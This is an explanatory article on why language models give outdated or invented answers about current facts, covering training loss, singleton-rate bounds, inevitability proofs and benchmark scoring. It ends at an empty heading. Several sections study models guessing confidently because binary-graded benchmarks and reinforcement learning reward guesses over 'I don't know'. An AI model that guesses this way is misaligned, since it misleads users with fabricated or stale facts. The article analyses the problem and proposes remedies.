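# Why language models give plausible but outdated or invented answers about current facts

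## How a language model comes to answer a question about the present

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. When asked about a current fact, it often gives a fluent, specific answer that is wrong. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023 and whose main training text ends in September 2022, "Who coaches PSG in 2026?" The model answered Tuchel. The correct answer was Luis Enrique, who took over at the French football club Paris Saint-Germain (PSG) in July 2023.

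Thomas Tuchel coached PSG from August 2018 to December 2020, so his name is a stale answer, meaning a wrong answer that was once correct. Mauricio Pochettino and then Christophe Galtier had succeeded him by September 2022, when the model's training text ended, so the answer was already out of date at that point.

When asked who coaches the Zagreb club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, the same model named Slaven Bilić. The coach was Nikica Jelavić. Bilić has never held the job, so the answer is invented rather than outdated (Elbadry and colleagues call it a confabulation). It is plausible because Bilić is a well-known Croatian coach who managed Lokomotiv Moscow in 2012–13. Confusing the two clubs would explain the error, but this is a guess. When asked who headed the Bank of England in 2014, the model correctly named Mark Carney. Later events cannot make that answer wrong, because the question is about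 a past year.

The three answers look alike on the page, so telling them apart requires a record of who held each post and when. Elbadry and colleagues built one from Wikidata, a public database. They treat a fact as a list of holders with start and end dates, so the correct answer depends on the date in the question. On questions whose correct answer became true only after September 2022, Llama 2 named a past holder 355 times and someone not on the list 864 times. Invented answers outnumbered outdated ones in all six models studied, which were small by current standards (2 to 9 billion parameters). The matching procedure probably inflates the gap somewhat, because it treats an ambiguous name as matching nobody.

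Outdated answers also differ in whether the training text could have included the current fact. Llama 2 named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Its training text ended while Wolf was still in office, so it could not have included the fact that Josh Shapiro had replaced him. The model also named Toshiba as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, although Sharp had bought the company well within the period that the text covers.

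### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each one coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Elbadry and colleagues always took the most probable token, so each token in "Tuchel" had the highest probability at its step.

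The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. This version of Llama 2 has 7 billion parameters, and pretraining sets their values. Meta pretrained the model on 2 trillion tokens of text from publicly available sources, according to its report *Llama 2* (2023). At each position in the text, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. A model that has been pretrained but not trained further is called a base model.

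The quantity that pretraining drives down is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = average of −log p(actual text)

Here p(actual text) is the probability that the model gives to a passage from the training data. This is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Its logarithm is therefore a sum over tokens, so the average can also be taken over single tokens. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the penalty, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the model is penalized very heavily for treating something that the text contains as nearly impossible.

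Suppose the training text contains the words "The PSG coach is" ten times, followed six times by Tuchel, three times by Pochettino and once by Galtier, with nothing in the surrounding text to separate the cases. A model gets the lowest average loss, 0.90, by giving the three names probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that gives 0.98 to Galtier, who was the coach in September 2022, and 0.01 to each of the others has an average loss of 4.15. Pretraining aims to reduce this loss, so it strongly favours the first model, even though the second would answer the question better on the day the text ends.

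The loss, then, measures agreement with text. Its formula includes neither truth nor date, but both can still have an effect through the text. When many sources state a fact correctly, the most likely continuation is also the true one, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts as widely repeated as Einstein's birthday. Similarly, if an article opens with "March 2019", a model lowers its loss by giving Tuchel a higher probability in what follows. But a sentence that was true in 2019 stays in the training data after it stops being true. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the data as a snapshot and claims that models treat it as if it all dated from the same time. This claim is a little too strong. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases where a model gave an outdated fact although the newer one could be recovered from it, and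 in most of them a date at the start of the prompt brought out the newer fact.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as in a quiz. Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, uses three main methods to turn the base model into one that answers questions.

Developers first fine-tune the model on prompts paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss as before. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) counts 939,344 prompts in the released collection for OLMo 2, a model with openly published training data. The examples teach the model to follow instructions and give its responses a suitable form. If nearly all the examples answer the question, the model also learns to answer nearly every question.

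In preference optimisation, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these choices to train a separate reward model to score answers as the raters would. They then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores, as *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Both methods favour true answers only as far as raters check the facts, because a rater who does not look up the coach of PSG can judge only how the answer reads.

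Reinforcement learning on graded answers replaces the rater with a program that marks each of the model's answers by a fixed rule, such as comparing it with a known solution. Training then makes the answers that pass more probable. For factual questions, this directly rewards true answers, but only those that were true when someone wrote the answer key. Under a key from autumn 2022, "Galtier" would be correct as the name of PSG's coach and "Luis Enrique" would be wrong.

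Developers combine these methods in different ways. Meta used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback for Llama 2. The more recent Olmo 3 Instruct went through several stages of training on text, then all three methods in the order given here (*The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, 2026).

Web search happens at the time of use and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The system sends a query to a search engine and places the results in the prompt, and the model predicts an answer from the question and the retrieved text together. A page from this season could supply the name Luis Enrique to a model whose training ended in 2022. A page from 2019 could instead introduce an error. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) deals with outdated documents that override an answer the model would otherwise have got right.

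### Cutoffs, errors and confidence

Developers usually publish a reported cutoff, the date on which a model's training data ends. Meta gives September 2022 for Llama 2's pretraining data and adds that some of the tuning data is more recent, up to July 2023. Luis Enrique took over at PSG that month, but the model still named Tuchel as coach. The reported cutoff describes the data, and a model's answers may lag well behind it. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced the distinction between this date and the effective cutoff, the date up to which a model's answers on a given subject are current.

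A model's false statements are usually called hallucinations, but the word has more than one meaning. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods, which include both the "Tuchel" and "Bilić" answers. They also mention a common alternative, under which the term means a statement with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. That definition excludes "Tuchel", because he is named as the coach of PSG in many sports reports from 2019. Elbadry and colleagues object that existing classifications put both errors under "factual fabrication", so a chatbot's operator cannot separate old facts from made-up ones. The objection is fair, because a stale answer, unlike an invented one, shows that the model has absorbed something true about the subject. A published hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes stale answers.

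A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, when it should have abstained. But a model that abstains on every question makes no errors and is useless, so an error rate means little without the share of questions the model answered.

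To abstain at the right moments, a system needs a measure of how likely its answer is to be right. The probability the model assigns to the answer can provide this if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. About 70 of every 100 answers given at 70% confidence should be right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. About 30 of those 100 answers are still wrong, and a forecaster who knows only that it rains on three days in ten and forecasts a 30% chance every morning is also calibrated.

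A model can also become poorly calibrated without changing, because the facts change. Suppose that when its training text ends, a model is right on 90 of 100 answers given at 90% confidence, and that a fifth of the facts behind those answers later change. If right and wrong answers are affected at the same rate, only about 72 are still right, but the model's confidence is still 90%.

### Five explanations

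Researchers have proposed several causes for these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that fitting the distribution of text produces errors by itself, especially on arbitrary facts that appear only once in the training data, and that tests which give no credit for "I don't know" teach models to guess. Another explanation is that fine-tuning on example answers and training on raters' preferences lead models to sound surer than they should. A fourth is that training text does not mark when each fact was true, so an old fact can outweigh a newer one that the model has also learned. Other researchers blame the system around the model for not looking up the answer. These explanations differ on whether anything inside the model marks an answer as doubtful or old, and on whether different rewards or a web search would be enough to prevent the error.

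## The view that errors follow from learning the distribution of text

False or outdated training text is one source of wrong answers, but Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts its training text well will still make false statements, even if the text contains no errors and the world never changes. One can estimate the rate of these false statements from the text.

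Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. People write such posts, so a model that predicts text well must give them some probability. But it can't infer from other text who ate what on which day, so when it writes such a post itself, the lunch it describes almost certainly never took place. A phone keyboard can use these probabilities to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but they produce fabrications when software uses them to write whole sentences. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. Systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn, and the argument gives no reason to expect errors on them.

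In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". To do this, they compared the task of producing a valid answer with that of recognising one.

### From producing answers to recognising them

In a collection of plausible statements, such as every claim of the form "this person's birthday is on that date", some are valid and the rest are errors. In the "Is-It-Valid" problem, a classifier receives one of these statements and has to decide whether it is valid. There is a 50% chance that the statement is drawn from the training text, which is assumed to contain only valid statements, and a 50% chance that it is an error picked at random.

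Any language model can serve as this classifier. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The threshold makes sense because 1/|E| is the chance that the examiner, picking errors at random, picks any particular one. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an erroneous statement, and err_iiv is the share of the examiner's statements that the classifier gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up.

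The factor of 2 comes from the coin toss. If the classifier accepts an error, that mistake adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because the examiner shows the error with that probability. The model generates the same error with a probability above 1/|E|, which adds more than twice as much to err.

Suppose that the classifier rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text. This adds 15 percentage points to err_iiv. If δ is zero, the model also puts 30% of its probability on statements below the threshold. Valid statements account for only a small part of that, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 30% falls on errors.

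The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as the example of a single birthday shows. Suppose that the text never gives a certain person's birthday, so the model assigns each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date and is wrong whenever the examiner shows the true one, which is half the time. With δ at zero, the bound on the error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%. If the model always replied "I don't know", it would make no errors, but δ would be 1, because the model would assign all its probability to a reply that the text never contains.

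The argument therefore depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues give a short reason why pretraining makes it so. They consider multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to total 1. At s = 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If the model gives these statements 60% of its probability and they make up 70% of the text, the slope is −0.1, so raising s a little lowers the loss. Training that keeps lowering the loss will remove the gap if the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

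A small δ, like calibration in general, is a modest requirement. Even a model that gives every statement the same probability meets it. The evidence that real base models have a small δ is somewhat indirect. Both papers cite GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before post-training and less so afterwards, but Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on such a test differs from calibration over the statements a model generates freely.

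The proof does not depend on predicting one token at a time or on a particular neural network design. It also covers errors unrelated to missing facts. A trigram model, the standard design of the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it uses only "out of" in both cases. It therefore cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", and Kalai and colleagues show that it must be wrong at least half the time. This error comes from the model's design, so reducing it requires a better model rather than more data.

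### Facts that appear only once

One can estimate the error rate on arbitrary facts by counting those that appear exactly once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random from a list of candidates, independently of the answers to other questions. The training data consists of N examples, each pairing a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions paired with their correct answer exactly once, divided by N.

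The singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question occurs only once, estimates how often a new question will be one the data never answered. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It works because, if one training example is removed at random, the chance that its question appears nowhere else in the data equals the singleton rate. If 20% of examples are singletons, then about 20% of new questions, drawn in the same way, will be new to the model. The model may well have memorised the singletons themselves, but we can still use their share to estimate how much is missing from the data.

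On the missing questions the model can only guess. Its probabilities cannot depend on answers it never saw, so one can imagine that the correct answers are still undecided when training ends. Whichever candidates the classifier accepts, it is then right half the time on average. Doubling this misclassification rate of one half gives an error rate of about 1 on the missing questions, so the overall error rate comes out close to sr. The full statement holds with a probability of at least 99%:

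err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong candidates for any question. For birthdays it is 364, so the second term is only 0.0055. The third term allows for chance in the sample and is large unless N is very large. With a singleton rate of 0.2, the bound is as follows.

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
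| 100 million | 0.015 | about 0.18 − δ |
| 1 million | 0.118 | about 0.08 − δ |
| 10,000 | 0.903 | below zero, so no constraint |

With these figures, the bound is above zero only with at least about 330,000 examples, even if δ is zero. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can come close to the bound. It memorises the answers it has seen, has a δ of zero and, with 100 million examples, errs at most 20.1% of the time. So under these assumptions, the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is close to the singleton rate.

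The 20% figure is an illustration, and neither paper measures the singleton rate in a real training corpus. Kalai and Vempala give reasons to expect the rate to differ by subject. In their hypothetical example, half of all posts about lunches appear only once, so about half of the lunches that a calibrated model reports would be false. References to academic papers usually appear in several places, such as authors' websites and publication indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Models have still invented many references, which shows that a low singleton rate does not guarantee a low error rate. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of these inventions.

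### Facts that change

Two of the theorem's assumptions matter for questions about the present: each question has one correct answer that never changes, and the training text contains no errors. Some recent facts satisfy both. Suppose a small football club appoints its first coach a week before the training text ends, and only one local newspaper reports it. Many similar appointments will have gone unreported, and a model asked about those can only guess. Kalai and Vempala make the same exception for papers published within the last day, which are too new for other texts to have cited.

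Changed facts satisfy neither assumption. Kalai and Vempala list outdated training data as a separate cause of errors and leave it out of their proof. The following point about changed facts is an inference from the definitions, not a result in either paper. In the earlier example, ten sentences name a coach of PSG, and only one names Galtier, who was the coach when the text ended. Because the text contains ten answers to this question, the question is not a singleton and adds nothing to sr. But a model that reproduces the proportions in the text names the wrong coach nine times out of ten.

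More data also affects the two kinds of fact differently. For arbitrary facts that stay fixed, a larger sample covers more of them. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that matched the training distribution exactly would make no errors, though it would need an impractical amount of data. For a fact that changes, such as who coaches PSG, an exact match produces the error. A larger sample of the same text would only give a more precise estimate of how often the text names each coach.

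Putting a date in every question could restore the theorem's assumptions, since a question such as "Who coached PSG in March 2019?" has a permanent answer. The singleton rate could then be high for questions about the last months before the training text ends, because few people had written about those months yet. But users rarely date their questions, and a question about a day after the text ends does not come from the distribution that the model learned. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to Llama 2's invented answers in the test by Elbadry and colleagues, although they look like the guesses it describes. The model's outdated answers need another explanation.

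Text can also repeat something that was never true. The best-known early test of this is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced in 2021 to measure how often models repeat common misconceptions. They called these errors imitative falsehoods. These falsehoods count as invented answers, but the model copied them from people. Kalai and colleagues classify these errors as "garbage in, garbage out" and do not analyze them formally. They add that post-training reduces some of them, including conspiracy theories.

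*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that if a share η of the training statements is false, the error rate cannot fall below about η, however much data one adds. This holds for a model that reproduces the proportions in its training text, but it need not hold if the software always picks the most probable answer. If 3% of the statements about each fact are wrong, this method will be right every time, because the true answer has a large majority. It fails when the majority is wrong, as with a popular misconception or outdated statements about a long-serving coach who has left. In the PSG example, it raises the error rate from 90% to 100%.

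### Experiments with rare and familiar facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between rare facts and false statements by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Each model trained on 10,000 lists, in which some facts recurred often and others appeared once, and then generated 10,000 of its own. As the share of facts appearing once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

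The direction of the relationship fits the theory, but the slope is only about half of what a perfectly calibrated model would show. The bound allows this because it subtracts miscalibration, which Miao and Kearns found to rise with the share of rare facts. The result also shows that the bound can be loose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the type of model and the data, and they tested only its general shape.

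They then used the theory to reduce errors, reasoning that if miscalibration lowers the bound, making a model overconfident about some true statements might lower the rate of false ones. They fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. In the T5-small test, about 28% of the facts appeared once, and they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each during the last third of training. The share of false statements in the model's free writing fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose. The gain depended heavily on the model's design. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, repetition late in training increased false statements, but repetition early in training reduced them by 8 to 10%.

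The 40% figure applies to text that the model writes unprompted. When Miao and Kearns gave the model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "birthday is", its error rate stayed about the same as before the repetition, whereas under ordinary training it kept falling slowly. A person asking a question is also prompting the model, so the method offers them little. The experiments also used only facts that don't change. Repeating a true statement makes the model more likely to produce it, and presumably the same would happen with a statement that has since become false.

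If a model makes an error about a fact it has learned, missing facts are not the only cause of errors. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for such errors in versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, with web search switched off. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes someone who could be either of the two, then adds one fact that rules one of them out. For example, one question describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. They also asked two separate questions about each pair to check whether the model had learned the relevant facts.

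Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and its settings, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. It had answered both incorrectly in at most 5.5% of the errors. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% but slightly raised Gemini's.

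Hu and colleagues argue that the errors occur when an association common in the training text, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, overrides the detail that decides the question. On this account, the errors still come from learning the distribution of text, but the model has the relevant fact and fails to use it. This also fits cases in which a model names a former office-holder but gives the current one when the question is worded differently.

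The evidence that frequency causes the errors is weaker than the evidence that the errors occur. Hu and colleagues could not inspect the training data, and their proof assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates, which nearly assumes the failure it is meant to explain. The results also went against the simplest version of the idea, that models favor the more famous scientist. Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that particular associations matter, such as a person's link with an award or an institution, rather than general fame.

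### Are the errors inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude from their proof that hallucination is inevitable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) do claim this in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, but their argument does not depend on training text or calibration. They define a formal world in which every input has exactly one correct output, given by a function f that a computer could calculate. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

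Xu and colleagues then construct an f that every model on a list gets wrong. They number the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and number the possible inputs in the same way. They set the correct output for input 0 to anything other than what model 0 produces, the correct output for input 1 to anything other than what model 1 produces, and continue this way through the list. Every model is then wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, they choose a correct output for each input that differs from what every model up to and including that number produces. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on input 5 and on every later one.

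*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* repeats the argument, although its own proof of infinitely many errors fails. The proof picks the model to contradict by computing k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so it guarantees only one error per model. The paper also gives a more concrete case, the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every case. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a list of the correct answers for those programs would solve the problem, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many. The halting argument requires the model to answer yes or no every time.

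These results establish that any given model will answer some questions wrongly, but not that people ask those questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this objection precise in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability, as would happen if a model failed only on questions longer than a million characters. They prove that with enough good data and a suitable training method, the probability of an error can be made arbitrarily small, even if infinitely many inputs still produce errors. Their proof makes no assumptions about the structure of language, so the amount of data needed may be enormous. It also uses a fixed set of acceptable answers, and they acknowledge that this ignores how correct answers change over time.

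In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the words mean. If so, a language model has no access to whether a statement is true, and its correct answers reflect only what people tend to write. The claim about access fits the loss function, which measures how well the model predicts text, not whether the text is true. But the argument applies equally to all birthdays, so it doesn't explain why models get an obscure person's birthday wrong far more often than Einstein's. The singleton rate, which is the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, offers a reason for that difference.

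Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that errors are inevitable with a simple system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything it cannot find or calculate. It has no more access to meaning than a language model has, and it makes no errors. Xu and colleagues would still count most of its replies as hallucinations, because in their formal world "I don't know" is wrong whenever the correct output is something else. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether abstaining counts as an error. The system also predicts text very poorly, so its δ is large, as the bound requires of any model that avoids errors.

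The reply works for gold and 3 + 8 because those answers don't change. A database compiled in September 2022 would list Galtier as the coach of PSG and would still return his name in 2026 instead of "I don't know". To avoid this, each entry that can change would need an expiry date, or the system would need a way to look up the answer again.

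## The view that scoring teaches models to guess

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to reply "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer, but models still guess. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. All three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT said "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek said "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

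That paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and is the peer-reviewed version of the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Both versions attribute hallucinations to the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains, just as a student gains by guessing in an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

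### Why abstaining is never the best choice

Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it scores every response either 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. A model's uncertainty about which responses would earn the point can be expressed as a probability that each response is right. They prove that abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever those probabilities are.

Under binary grading, the expected score of a response is the probability that the grader gives it a 1, so an abstention has an expected score of 0. Every question has a finite list of plausible responses, and at least one of them earns the point. Their probabilities of earning it therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a higher expected score than "I don't know". For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365 if it names any date. The same reasoning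 applies to models with web search, because a guess still has a higher expected score than an abstention when the search finds nothing useful.

This shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which analyzes four other popular tests, distinguishes multiple-choice questions from those where the model writes its own answer. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, but a model writing its own answer gains from guessing only when it has some information about what the answer is. The blind guess at a birthday is worth 0.0027 points, which almost any other pressure in training could outweigh. But a model that is 40% sure of an answer gives up 0.4 points on average every time it abstains.

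### Ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four public model rankings (leaderboards) to find out how common binary grading is. HELM Capabilities uses five of the benchmarks and the Open LLM Leaderboard uses six, with three in common. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each have their own leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Leaderboard | Grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
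|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA | HELM and Open LLM | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | HELM and Open LLM | Program checks that the response follows instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | HELM | Comparison with a known answer | None |
| WildBench | HELM | Language model gives 1 to 10 points | Partial |
| BBH | Open LLM | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, hardest level | Open LLM | Comparison with a known answer | None |
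| MuSR | Open LLM | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Own | Code must pass tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Own | Multiple choice or comparison with a known answer | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading. The exception, WildBench, uses conversations with real users. Under its grading instructions, a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues infer from this wording that "I don't know" may score lower than an answer that contains invented facts.

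The sample is small and covers only tests that leaderboards feature. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, and some reward abstention. One is BBQ, a test of social bias with questions such as which of two people fleeing a crime scene planted the bomb. The correct answer to that question is that one can't tell. Most of the ten benchmarks test mathematics, programming, reasoning or following instructions, and none focuses on current facts. But developers pay attention to these tests. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reports results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

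Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help, because abstaining lowers a model's score on nearly all other tests. By contrast, one new test can fix a model's habit of starting too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its other scores. Measuring calibration alongside accuracy, as Humanity's Last Exam does, is not enough either. A model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

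### Stating the penalty

They propose changing how existing benchmarks are scored and stating the new rule in each question. Each question would include a confidence target t and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

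The size of the penalty makes t the point at which answering starts to pay. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering gives

expected score = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below t. A model with 60% confidence in its answer should therefore answer under the lowest of these three targets and abstain under the other two.

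| Target t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The September 2025 text gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds, so a model with 70% confidence would raise its expected score by answering, even though the instruction is to answer only above 75%. The *Nature* version has the correct figure of 3. It also describes an equivalent rule that is easier to grasp, in which an error scores 0 and an abstention scores t points. When t is 0.75, answering raises a model's expected score only if its confidence is above 75%.

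Penalizing errors is an old idea, but telling the model the penalty is new. If the penalty is hidden, a developer has to choose one level of caution for the model, and no level is best for every penalty. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well under all of them by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by asking the same questions with several different penalties and comparing the results, without asking the model to report its confidence as a number.

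### A test on four models

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces errors. Their chosen method has the model answer each question twice and then judge whether the answers agree. If they do, the model gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers were calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

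| Model | Correct, without and with the method | Wrong, without and with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The method removed more wrong answers than correct ones for every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the method raised all four scores, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro.

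Kalai and colleagues add that the method also raised scores by 0.01 to 0.02 when the model was told that errors carried no penalty. This is weaker support than it seems, because they had to change the method for that case. The model could not abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead. The small gain comes from the second attempt, not from abstention.

Stating the penalty in the question made a difference even without the method. With a penalty of 1, stating it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The rule can reward good judgement about when to answer, but the models did not adjust enough to higher penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions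 were to answer only when more than 75% confident.

### Do test scores shape models this strongly?

The SimpleQA experiment shows which behaviour accuracy scores reward, but it does not show that those scores caused models to guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes two ways scores could affect a model.

Scoring teaches models to guess directly through reinforcement learning on graded answers. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, generates several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, any response without the right number scores zero. If one answer in a group is a lucky guess and another is "I don't know", training makes the guess more likely and "I don't know" less likely.

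The indirect way is selection, in which developers compare versions of a model and keep those with the best scores. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues rely mainly on this route, arguing that scores guide the choice of data, model designs and training methods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also attributes overconfidence after reinforcement learning from human feedback to binary grading. But that training rewards answers that raters prefer, so benchmark scores could influence it only through developers' choices.

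SimpleQA results give some reason to doubt the strongest form of the claim. Without any stated rule, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of questions, Grok 4 on 4%, GPT-5 on 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 33%. Their developers all face the same public benchmarks, so the benchmarks alone can't determine how often a model guesses. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every SimpleQA question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while its later GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors by abstaining, with slightly lower accuracy. Binary scoring looks like a real pressure, but one a developer can resist by accepting a somewhat lower ranking.

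Some developers and testers already subtract points for errors. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The AA-Omniscience benchmark also penalizes wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues consider the net score a better measure than accuracy but note that its 50% confidence threshold does not suit every situation.

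### The cost of abstaining

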